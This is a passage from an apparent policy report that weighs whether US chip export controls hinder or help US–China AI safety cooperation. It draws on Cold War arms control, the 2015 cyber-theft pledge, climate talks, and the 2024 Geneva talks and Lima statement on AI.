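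The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed the day before the SALT agreements, dealt with a more immediate danger. Soviet and American warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and barred them from aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them, even when US–Soviet relations were at their worst in the 1980s.

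A captain who broke these rules endangered his own crew and gained little, so each navy had good reason to follow them. This is the closest of the 1972 agreements to the stag hunt. It also did not require either government to give up any weapons.

### What the Cuban missile crisis changed

The Cuban Missile Crisis probably explains the timing of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both governments had proposed a direct line before October 1962, but it was only after the crisis that they agreed to build one without first settling the rest of the disarmament agenda.

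The Cuban missile crisis's part in the test ban is less certain. Washington had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting it until late spring 1963, more than six months after the crisis. By then he and Kennedy had exchanged secret messages, and in June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. The missile crisis made both sides keener on a test ban, but it did not settle their dispute over inspections.

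Other crises made agreement harder. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of a test ban at that month's Paris summit. In 1961 the Soviet Union broke a three-year moratorium on testing during a confrontation over Berlin, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons over the next year or so. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the start of SALT by more than a year.

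The 1972 SALT agreements grew out of the arms race itself, not a crisis like the one over Cuba. This supports part of the opportunity claim, because two governments that expected to spend heavily without gaining an advantage had reason to stop. The embargo was compatible with arms control, but there is much less support for the idea that it helped. The documents that Burr and Montford collected show US officials worrying about world opinion, pressure from allies, Soviet weapons and nuclear proliferation. Technology controls do not appear among these motives.

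### Jackson–Vanik and the attempt at linkage

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay part of its wartime debt, and the United States would, if Congress approved, give Soviet goods the lower tariffs that most other countries already had. In August, the Soviet government had already imposed a tax on emigrants with higher education, which fell heavily on Jews trying to leave.

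Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying the lower tariffs and US government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive the ban if a country gave assurances that it would let more people leave. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and Kissinger sought private assurances about future emigration. In October 1974 Jackson announced an understanding and spoke of 60,000 visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied promising any increase.

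President Ford signed the Jackson–Vanik amendment into law on 3 January 1975. Congress had also capped new government credit for the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, which made Moscow's reward for compliance much smaller. On 14 January Kissinger announced that the Soviet government had rejected the 1972 trade agreement. The table gives the approximate number of Jews who left the Soviet Union in selected years.

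| Year | Jewish emigrants |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 |
| 1973 | 35,000 |
| 1974 | 21,000 |
| 1975 | 13,000 |
| 1979 | 51,000 |
| 1984 | About 900 |

These numbers are too mixed to show that linkage simply backfired. Emigration had already fallen sharply in 1974, before the amendment became law, and it peaked in 1979, while the trade restrictions were still in force and Moscow wanted the US Senate to approve a second SALT treaty. The amendment had some success elsewhere. Romania accepted its terms in 1975 and Hungary in 1978, and both received the lower tariffs. But the United States lost its trade agreement with the Soviet Union, the amendment's main target, and did not get the 60,000 visas.

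Arms control talks continued after the trade agreement collapsed. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed the outline of a second SALT treaty in November 1974, and their negotiators kept working on it. In 1976 the two governments also signed a treaty limiting nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. Neither government had made the arms talks depend on trade, so the failure of the trade agreement did not have to end them. This favours keeping AI safety talks separate from trade talks too.

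Jackson–Vanik is a poor guide to whether trade concessions could secure an agreement on AI safety. It concerned how Moscow treated its own citizens, and Soviet leaders saw the demand as interference in domestic affairs. An AI accident could harm both the United States and China, so each would gain something from a safety commitment even without a trade concession. Two of the problems with Jackson–Vanik could easily recur, though. Jackson made Moscow's concession public, which made it humiliating to grant, and Congress reduced the reward before Moscow had complied.

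### SALT II and the invasion of Afghanistan

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. The treaty already faced strong Senate opposition when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

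Carter also restricted grain sales and tightened the technology embargo. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted to go further. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow* records that in September 1981 a senior Commerce Department official told senators that controls on militarily useful technology might have to be tighter. The invasion led to both the stricter controls and the failure of arms control, so the fact that they coincided does not show that tighter export controls make treaties fail.

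Even then, both governments said they would respect the main SALT II limits, and the United States did so until 1986. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which allowed inspectors into missile bases. That year American politicians were furious that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had broken CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The INF Treaty is the best example of an ambitious agreement signed after several years of tighter export controls, although it depended on Gorbachev accepting inspections that his predecessors had refused.

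The embargo outlasted all these treaties. CoCom's members cut the list by a third in 1990 and then by half in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals can also help each other prevent accidents, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about its locks for nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that such help depends on the nature of the technology as well as a shared interest in preventing accidents. A government can describe a simple device without revealing much else. For a complex one, scientists from both countries may have to work closely together for a long time, which requires more trust and exposes more secrets.

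The early locks on American nuclear weapons were simple, and a Pentagon official described them in a public speech in December 1962. By the 1990s the locks were far more complicated and built into the warhead's design. When China asked for help with similar locks, the Clinton administration still cared whether Chinese weapons were secure, but it refused because explaining the locks might have revealed too much about American weapons.

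American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did cooperate in other areas. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer and eager to learn. Exchanges between the laboratories in the 1990s stopped after accusations in Washington that China had stolen warhead designs. The two governments later built a nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Unofficial contacts continue, and in July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre. The obstacle claim is most convincing here, because both governments want to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, yet official cooperation still broke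 down.

Ding's distinction is useful for deciding what to share about AI. Two laboratories can exchange a written testing procedure without exchanging their models, but studying why a particular model deceives its users may require access to that model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that research on verification and on shared protocols is especially suitable for cooperation between rivals.

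### Where the nuclear analogy weakens

Analysts could learn most of what they needed to verify SALT I from satellite photographs of missile silos. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. An AI training run also releases nothing like the radioactive debris that allowed analysts to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Nuclear-style agencies for AI would therefore need inspectors, or technical means of checking chips, to do what satellites did in 1972.

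The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and could order production to stop. Private companies own most of the compute in the United States and earn money from the same chips that a treaty might limit. The US government would have to impose any agreement on these companies, which could lobby against it. But they also keep records of their chips and customers that a regulator could demand, whereas the Soviet military published very little.

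The two Cold War economies were also largely separate. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* explains that CoCom was easier to enforce because the blocs traded little, partly because Stalin had kept the Soviet Union and its allies out of the Marshall Plan. The embargo therefore disrupted little existing business. A new US chip rule can take away a Chinese company's supplier and an American company's customer overnight, so it is more likely to provoke retaliation. US–China trade also gives Washington and Beijing more to offer each other in a bargain than Washington and Moscow had.

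The embargo included an arrangement that resembles AI verification much more closely than counting missile silos does. In 1974 the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* raised the performance limit for computers that communist countries could buy under a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. It kept the restrictions on the technology for making computers. For most machines under the new limit, the buyer had to sign a statement of peaceful use and grant access to the site. The seller's staff were to visit every month, or every quarter for slower machines, to check that the computer had not moved and was still doing the approved work.

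These terms appear in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). They show that American officials once thought it practical to sell computers to a rival in return for regular inspections. However, the inspectors worked for the company that wanted to make the next sale, and the government sometimes waived its own conditions. In October 1976 the White House approved the sale of a Control Data Corporation computer to China even though the terms fell short of the required safeguards. The secretary of state had concluded that the sale served US foreign policy interests.

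## Two earlier US–China agreements, on cyber theft and on climate

The Cold War offers few examples of rivals making agreements while their economies depended on each other. The United States and China have made two such agreements. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. They also set out new steps that day on a climate deal from the year before, as Spetalnick and Martina reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (2015). Washington obtained the hacking promise after threatening sanctions. The climate deal concerned a danger that both countries face, as an AI safety agreement would.

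### The sanctions threat and the promise

American officials accept that governments spy on each other. After hackers stole US government personnel records, apparently for Beijing, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Washington wanted to outlaw only the hacking of private companies to benefit their competitors. Segal (2022) explains in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* that Washington was slow to confront Beijing about this because it needed Chinese help with Iran and North Korea, and because public accusations might have revealed how it tracked the hackers.

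In February 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a Chinese army unit to attacks on 115 companies in the United States. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, and Beijing cancelled a military dialogue on cyber issues in protest. Obama signed an order in April 2015 that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks, including the theft of trade secrets.

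At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's first state visit, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that the administration was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. The administration reportedly shelved the sanctions after all-night talks, though Fortune noted that they remained possible.

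According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for disputes about those requests. The agreement did not include inspections or penalties.

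Both governments could sign without admitting anything, because each was promising not to commit a kind of theft it denied committing. Obama said at the announcement that the United States did not engage in it, and China had also publicly denied it. The words "knowingly" and "intent" created a further difficulty. A government can say it did not know what its contractors were doing, and the intent behind a theft can be unclear, since stolen navigation software may be as useful to an air force as to an airline. Segal and Laskai point out in *A New Old Threat* that hacking a defence contractor might not count as a breach.

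The agreement had no means of enforcement except the American threat, which Obama repeated beside Xi. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), he also asked, "Are words followed by action?"

### Counting the intrusions

The best-known attempt to answer him is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, a security company that by then owned Mandiant. FireEye used data from its own investigations, monitoring service and detection products to review 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese state interests. It counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

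FireEye also found that the number of compromises active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But 13 of the groups entered corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan after the promise. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye did not see them take any data.

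FireEye could count only the intrusions it could see, mostly at its own customers. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Carmakal, told Congress in a *Prepared Statement* (2024) that its investigators often discover Chinese intrusions months or years after they began. FireEye published its May 2016 figure in June, so it probably missed intrusions that nobody had found yet. But late discovery cannot easily explain a decline that began two years earlier. Vanderlee, another Mandiant analyst, estimated more cautiously in *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (2022) that intrusions fell by half or more between 2013 and 2016. The decline was probably real, but its size is uncertain, and all these figures come from one company and its subsidiary.

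### Why the hacking fell

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes a Chinese army unit. FireEye's monthly count is about 60. |
| April 2014 | The count is above 70. |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five army officers. |
| Mid-2014 | The count begins to fall. |
| August 2015 | Newspapers report that sanctions may be coming. |
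| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the promise. |
| December 2015 | Xi reorganises the armed forces and puts military cyber operations under a new force. |
| May 2016 | The count is below five. |

The decline was already a year old when the sanctions threat and the promise were made, so neither can have started it. The threat may have sped it up, since the steepest drop came in the summer before the visit, according to a news report on FireEye's findings carried by NDTV. FireEye suspected that the hackers were holding back to avoid embarrassing Xi. The timing of the 2014 indictments better matches the start of the decline. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited the indictments and Mandiant's 2013 exposure of the army unit, though as Mandiant's founder he had a stake in that explanation.

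China's military reorganisation may help explain the fall, even though Xi announced it after most of the fall had happened. Vanderlee dates several substantial changes to 2014 to 2016, and Xi's campaign against corruption had been discouraging officers from using state resources for private hacking since 2012. Kozy (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that the army had planned its reforms long in advance and that economic espionage passed to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The ministry used contractors and was better at avoiding detection. If Kozy is right, part of the fall was a pause while the ministry took over the work, and another part may reflect theft that FireEye could no longer detect.

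The geographical evidence is mixed. FireEye saw compromises decline across the United States and 25 other countries taken together, which favours a cause inside China over a bargain with Washington. But Segal and Laskai report that Chinese attacks increased in Southeast Asia in 2015 as they fell in the United States, which suggests that Beijing was restraining its hackers for diplomatic reasons. Most likely, the threat of sanctions produced China's promise and perhaps some months of restraint, while exposure, indictments and military reform caused most of the remaining decline.

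### When the theft resumed

In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative alleged that China had broken the promise. That July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" Chinese compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, told Reuters that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015.

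Both statements can be true, because the promise covered the purpose of hacking, not the amount. Carmakal told Congress that the volume stayed relatively low until about 2020, but a smaller number of well-chosen thefts would still break the agreement. US prosecutors later alleged that one group had stolen commercial secrets in October 2015, a month after Xi's visit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) described Chinese theft of intellectual property as "at industrial scale".

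Segal offers two explanations for the return of cyber theft. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may only have wanted diplomatic credit for a reorganisation it had already planned. In 2018 Segal and Laskai wrote that Chinese leaders had embraced the American distinction between commercial and other spying, but by 2022 Segal thought they never had. Alternatively, US tariffs and technology restrictions may have left Beijing with little reason to keep its word. If so, that would be good evidence for the obstacle claim, but it cannot explain a theft in October 2015, before the tariff war.

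The failed promise in turn contributed to the trade war, because the Trump administration used a report containing the Trade Representative's finding to justify its tariffs. The administration then asked China for the same concession again, demanding an end to the hacking before it would ease the trade war.

A threat to withhold chips might extract an AI safety promise just as quickly. Whether the promise lasted would depend partly on what it covered. The former US diplomat Kimmel calls the 2015 agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" and observes that neither government trusts the other to judge intent. A promise not to train AI models for hostile purposes would have the same weakness, because it also depends on intent. Inspectors could at least check a limit on the number of chips in a data centre by counting them.

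### Climate targets and the tariff war

Neither government had to threaten the other to reach the climate agreement. In Beijing in November 2014, Obama said the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. Each government chose its own targets and would pursue them through domestic policy, so neither had to accept the other's inspectors. The White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) built on those targets and set out a shared aim for that December's Paris conference, which produced the Paris Agreement.

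The tariff war of 2018–2019 is a poor test of whether such cooperation can survive economic conflict, because high-level climate cooperation had already withered when the US administration stopped wanting it. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, more than a year before the first large tariffs on Chinese goods.

Some technical work continued. An American and a Chinese official jointly led the negotiations on how countries should report their emissions, and the negotiations produced a common set of rules in December 2018. China also kept its 2014 targets. In September 2020, when relations with Washington were very poor, Xi promised that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060.

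China had its own reasons to persist, including dirty air and a large industry making solar panels and batteries. This is encouraging for matching domestic rules on AI, since a government may keep a rule that serves its own interests even if its rival drops out. But safety testing slows companies down and, unlike making solar panels, gives them nothing to sell abroad, so a government in a close race has more reason to abandon a rule that requires it.

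### Glasgow and the Taiwan crisis

Joe Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement in 2021 and tried to keep climate talks on a separate track from other disputes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this approach in September, telling the US climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship became a desert. The two countries still issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. China said it would draw up a plan to control methane, and the two governments agreed to set up a working group on climate action. Most of Trump's tariffs were still in force at the time, so they had not made cooperation impossible.

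The talks stopped nine months later, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing, which regards the island as part of China, had strongly objected to the visit. On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal migrants, criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change. Drug control later became a separate bargaining issue when Washington linked tariffs to fentanyl.

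A US official complained that halting climate cooperation would only "punish the world", and a Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that Washington should "stop making excuses for its own mistakes" (Newsgd, *US urged to 'stop making excuses' on climate*). A climate expert cited in the state-run China Daily called political trust a fundamental premise of any cooperation between the two countries (Hou, 2022, *China suspends climate talks with US*). Supporters of separate tracks hope that governments can work together on a common danger even without such trust.

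The suspension may have done little harm to the climate. Experts interviewed for *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key* (Borenstein and Larson, 2022) hoped that policies already under way in both countries would matter more than the suspended talks. Eleven days after Beijing's announcement, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained large subsidies for clean energy. Biden and Xi met in Bali that November and agreed to resume climate talks.

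Kerry travelled to Beijing in July 2023, and that November the two governments issued a joint statement after talks at Sunnylands, an estate in California. They backed a global goal of tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and said their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. They also agreed to start the working group they had promised in Glasgow two years earlier. China did not commit to stop building coal power stations.

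### Withdrawing talks as a punishment

Beijing had used the same tactic in 2014, when it cancelled the cyber dialogue over the indictments. Segal explains that Washington wanted those talks more than Beijing did, so China could offer or withdraw them depending on the state of the relationship. A government that values talks less than its rival does can punish the rival by ending them and lose little itself. The same reasoning probably applied to climate in 2022.

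Like China, the United States has let one dispute damage another negotiation. President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the SALT II treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Separating negotiations from other disputes works only if both governments do it. Even if Washington excluded chip controls from AI safety talks, Beijing could still suspend the talks over Taiwan.

A three-month interruption matters less for emissions, which build up over decades, than it would for an AI incident channel, which officials might need within hours. Such a channel could also fail while formally open. When a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two countries' crisis phone line. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. The two governments held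 their first formal talks on AI in 2024.

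## The 2024 talks in Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI risk, nineteen months after the first broad US chip controls. They reached no agreement. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chip controls were in force both times, so comparing the two meetings helps test the claim that economic rivalry prevents agreement on AI safety.

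### The Woodside mandate

Biden and Xi authorised the talks on 15 November 2023 at a summit in Woodside, California, a month after Washington had closed the main loophole in its chip rules. Each government published its own summary. In the US version, archived by the American Presidency Project, the leaders wanted government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among areas for cooperation, with no mention of safety or advanced systems. The Chinese wording, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted was vaguer, left Beijing free to bring other subjects to the talks.

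According to the same Chinese summary, Xi told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and that stifling China's technology was a way to contain the country.

The Biden administration had needed time to get AI onto the leaders' agenda. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about the export controls. Gewirtz thinks Chinese leaders changed their minds when they saw that other countries expected the two AI powers to show leadership, and that they had little to lose by talking.

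### The agenda and the delegations

Just before the meeting, the two governments described its agenda differently. US officials told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and that they expected no joint statement (Axios, *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China*, 2024). One official added that US "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (BusinessLIVE, *US, China to discuss AI risks*, 2024). The Chinese announcement listed an agreed agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024). Chinese delegates could raise chip controls under the last item, but the Americans had already ruled out negotiating over them.

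Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side. His team included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and from four government bodies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry.

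In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between these teams. They write that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. The official lists only partly support this. A diplomat led the Chinese team, but it also included the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI in China. The lists name agencies, not individual experts, so it is hard to judge how much technical knowledge either team had.

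### Conflicting accounts of the meeting

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, an article in The Economist, cites people familiar with the talks who said the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls. The second account describes linkage, whereas the first could mean only that the officials cared more about chips.

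Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans came to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese delegates wanted the controls lifted. This explanation could fit either version. Singer adds that a trade of "chips for safety" was rejected in 2024.

China's Foreign Ministry described the talks differently. According to its summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, both sides presented their views on AI risks and their measures to address them. The Chinese side also called for the United Nations to lead global governance and took a "stern stance" on US restrictions.

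The American summary supports that account on the main point. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two sides "exchanged perspectives" on AI safety and risk management in a "candid and constructive" discussion. The Americans also raised their own complaint, about China's misuse of AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote that the meeting produced no significant results but identified critical risks that needed more work. This suggests that neither side refused to discuss risks.

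Governments tend to describe unsuccessful meetings politely, so their summaries don't rule out the Economist's version. But the Los Angeles Times account fits the rest of the evidence better. The Chinese delegates probably said something about risk, treated loss of control as a remote problem and pressed hardest on chips.

Most of the detail about the talks comes from former US officials and unnamed attendees. The Chinese account is mainly the official summary and commentary by scholars and state media. Two weeks after the meeting, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Keeping the genie bottled*, called it a key step in maintaining communication and controlling risks. Two years later, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, still described it as "cautious but meaningful" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Observers cited in the state media report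 *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Global Times) blamed Washington's "obsession" with competing over AI for hindering cooperation. On that view, export controls were a fair subject for the meeting because they bore on whether Washington really wanted to cooperate.

### Safety limits as a trap

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". An equal limit on both countries' AI would preserve the American lead in compute. Even an exchange of safety data might show Washington what Chinese developers can do. The Economist reports that some in China suspect American labs of using safety to control the technology's development, and some fear data sharing is a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets.

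The chip controls, and Sullivan's call in 2022 for the largest possible lead, made this reading plausible. By 2024 the Biden administration was asking Beijing to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while withholding the chips needed to build it. The Americans may well have been sincere about safety, but a Chinese official had no easy way to tell a proposal meant to prevent accidents from one meant to slow China down.

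Sullivan helped shape the export controls, and the word "naturally" makes the suspicion sound like a Chinese habit rather than a response to American policy. There is some evidence of such a habit, since Beijing was also slow to accept a statement on nuclear weapons that had nothing to do with chips. Many Americans were suspicious too. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics of engagement who argue that Beijing uses such talks as cover for complaints about export controls.

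Another explanation is that Chinese officials took extreme risks less seriously. Sullivan says they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities, and so found loss of control "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that they were so uninterested in human-level AI or unaware of its risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

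*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 US and Chinese policy and company documents collected the month before the Geneva meeting. It found at least moderate overlap between the two countries' documents on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. But overlap on broad categories such as transparency and reliability reveals little about whether the officials in Geneva worried about losing control of AI.

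The writer Sebastian Mallaby reports in The Wire China that people raised AI safety without prompting when he visited Chinese research institutes and technology companies. This surprised him because friends from the Biden administration had suggested they would not. Researchers and company staff may have been more worried than the diplomats Beijing sent to Geneva.

### The wording agreed in Lima

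Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) contains both points in nearly the same words. The ministry's main summary, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence but not the one on military AI. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, adds that humans should have this control "instead of AI", which the other versions only imply.

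The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system could still interpret radar warnings or recommend targets to the person deciding, and a leader with five minutes to choose might rely on it heavily. The two governments did not define human control or set up any way to check it.

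### A year of negotiation

Washington had wanted this statement at Woodside. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) considered it "low-hanging fruit", and one thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it. But Beijing would not commit, and the summit did not set up formal talks on the subject. Instead, Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, were to keep discussing it.

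Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis of that failure, suggests that the proposal may have looked unattractive because it required nothing new of Washington, which had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in such decisions. It also mentions reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it.

Russia was another difficulty because, Sullivan writes, it had opposed similar language in international bodies, and a joint statement with the United States would separate China from Russia. As late as September 2024, China declined to endorse a document from a conference in Seoul that contained a similar commitment. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*,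 2024).

The Geneva meeting may have contributed little to the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's summary mentions such uses. VOV World's report on the Lima summit, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, indicates that the Geneva delegates probably did not discuss nuclear decisions. The statement seems more likely to have come from the continuing contact between Sullivan and Wang.

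### Agreement alongside chip controls

The two presidents agreed on the statement while still in dispute over chips. In Lima, Xi criticised the American policy of a "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. Biden defended it, and Sullivan told reporters that the administration would urge its successor to continue it. On 2 December the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, adding restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and chip-making equipment. The nuclear statement remained in place. In 2026 Sun was proposing to extend it to other nuclear powers, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*.

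The statement could coexist with the controls because it gave neither government a reason to cheat. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, whatever the other did. A government that let an AI system launch its missiles would risk starting a nuclear war by accident, even if its rival showed restraint. The two leaders therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma or even a stag hunt. They also did not have to give up chips, expose secrets or admit inspectors.

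The Lima statement is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to slow the development of AI, because it required no change in policy. Sullivan acknowledged at the time that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He values the statement as a first step and argues that no security agreement with Beijing is easy. If he is right, a limit on training frontier models would be harder to negotiate, because it would require much more of two governments that needed over a year to agree on one sentence.

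The Geneva talks, by contrast, were about advanced AI itself, and the United States was restricting China's means of building it. Washington tried to keep the talks separate from the restrictions, but Beijing did not accept this. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, concluded a week after the meeting that the two governments could not fully separate AI talks from their wider relationship.

The Geneva talks therefore support the claim that the chip contest is an obstacle to AI safety governance, though less strongly than the Economist's account suggests. The chip controls contributed to Beijing's early reluctance and took up much of the meeting. But Washington had expected no joint statement before the talks began, so they would probably have produced little even if nobody had mentioned chips.

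The evidence for the opportunity claim is weaker. If Singer is right about what the Chinese delegates wanted, the controls gave Beijing one reason to attend, but Washington had already refused to bargain over them. There is no sign that the controls helped produce the Lima statement.

Chip controls also do not explain why the dialogue lapsed after Biden left office. Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue it but found little interest. Gewirtz recalls that senior officials in the new administration openly mocked the idea of AI safety, which left Beijing without an American partner for such talks until Washington's attitude changed in 2026.

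## The 2025 fight over chips and rare earths and the trade truce

The US–China dialogue on AI risk lapsed in 2025, but the two governments negotiated over trade in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. By November they had a truce that covered tariffs, export controls, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Under the opportunity claim, bargaining like this should give governments a chance to deal with AI safety as well, but the US and China did not take that chance in 2025.

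### Tariffs, a chip and seven metals

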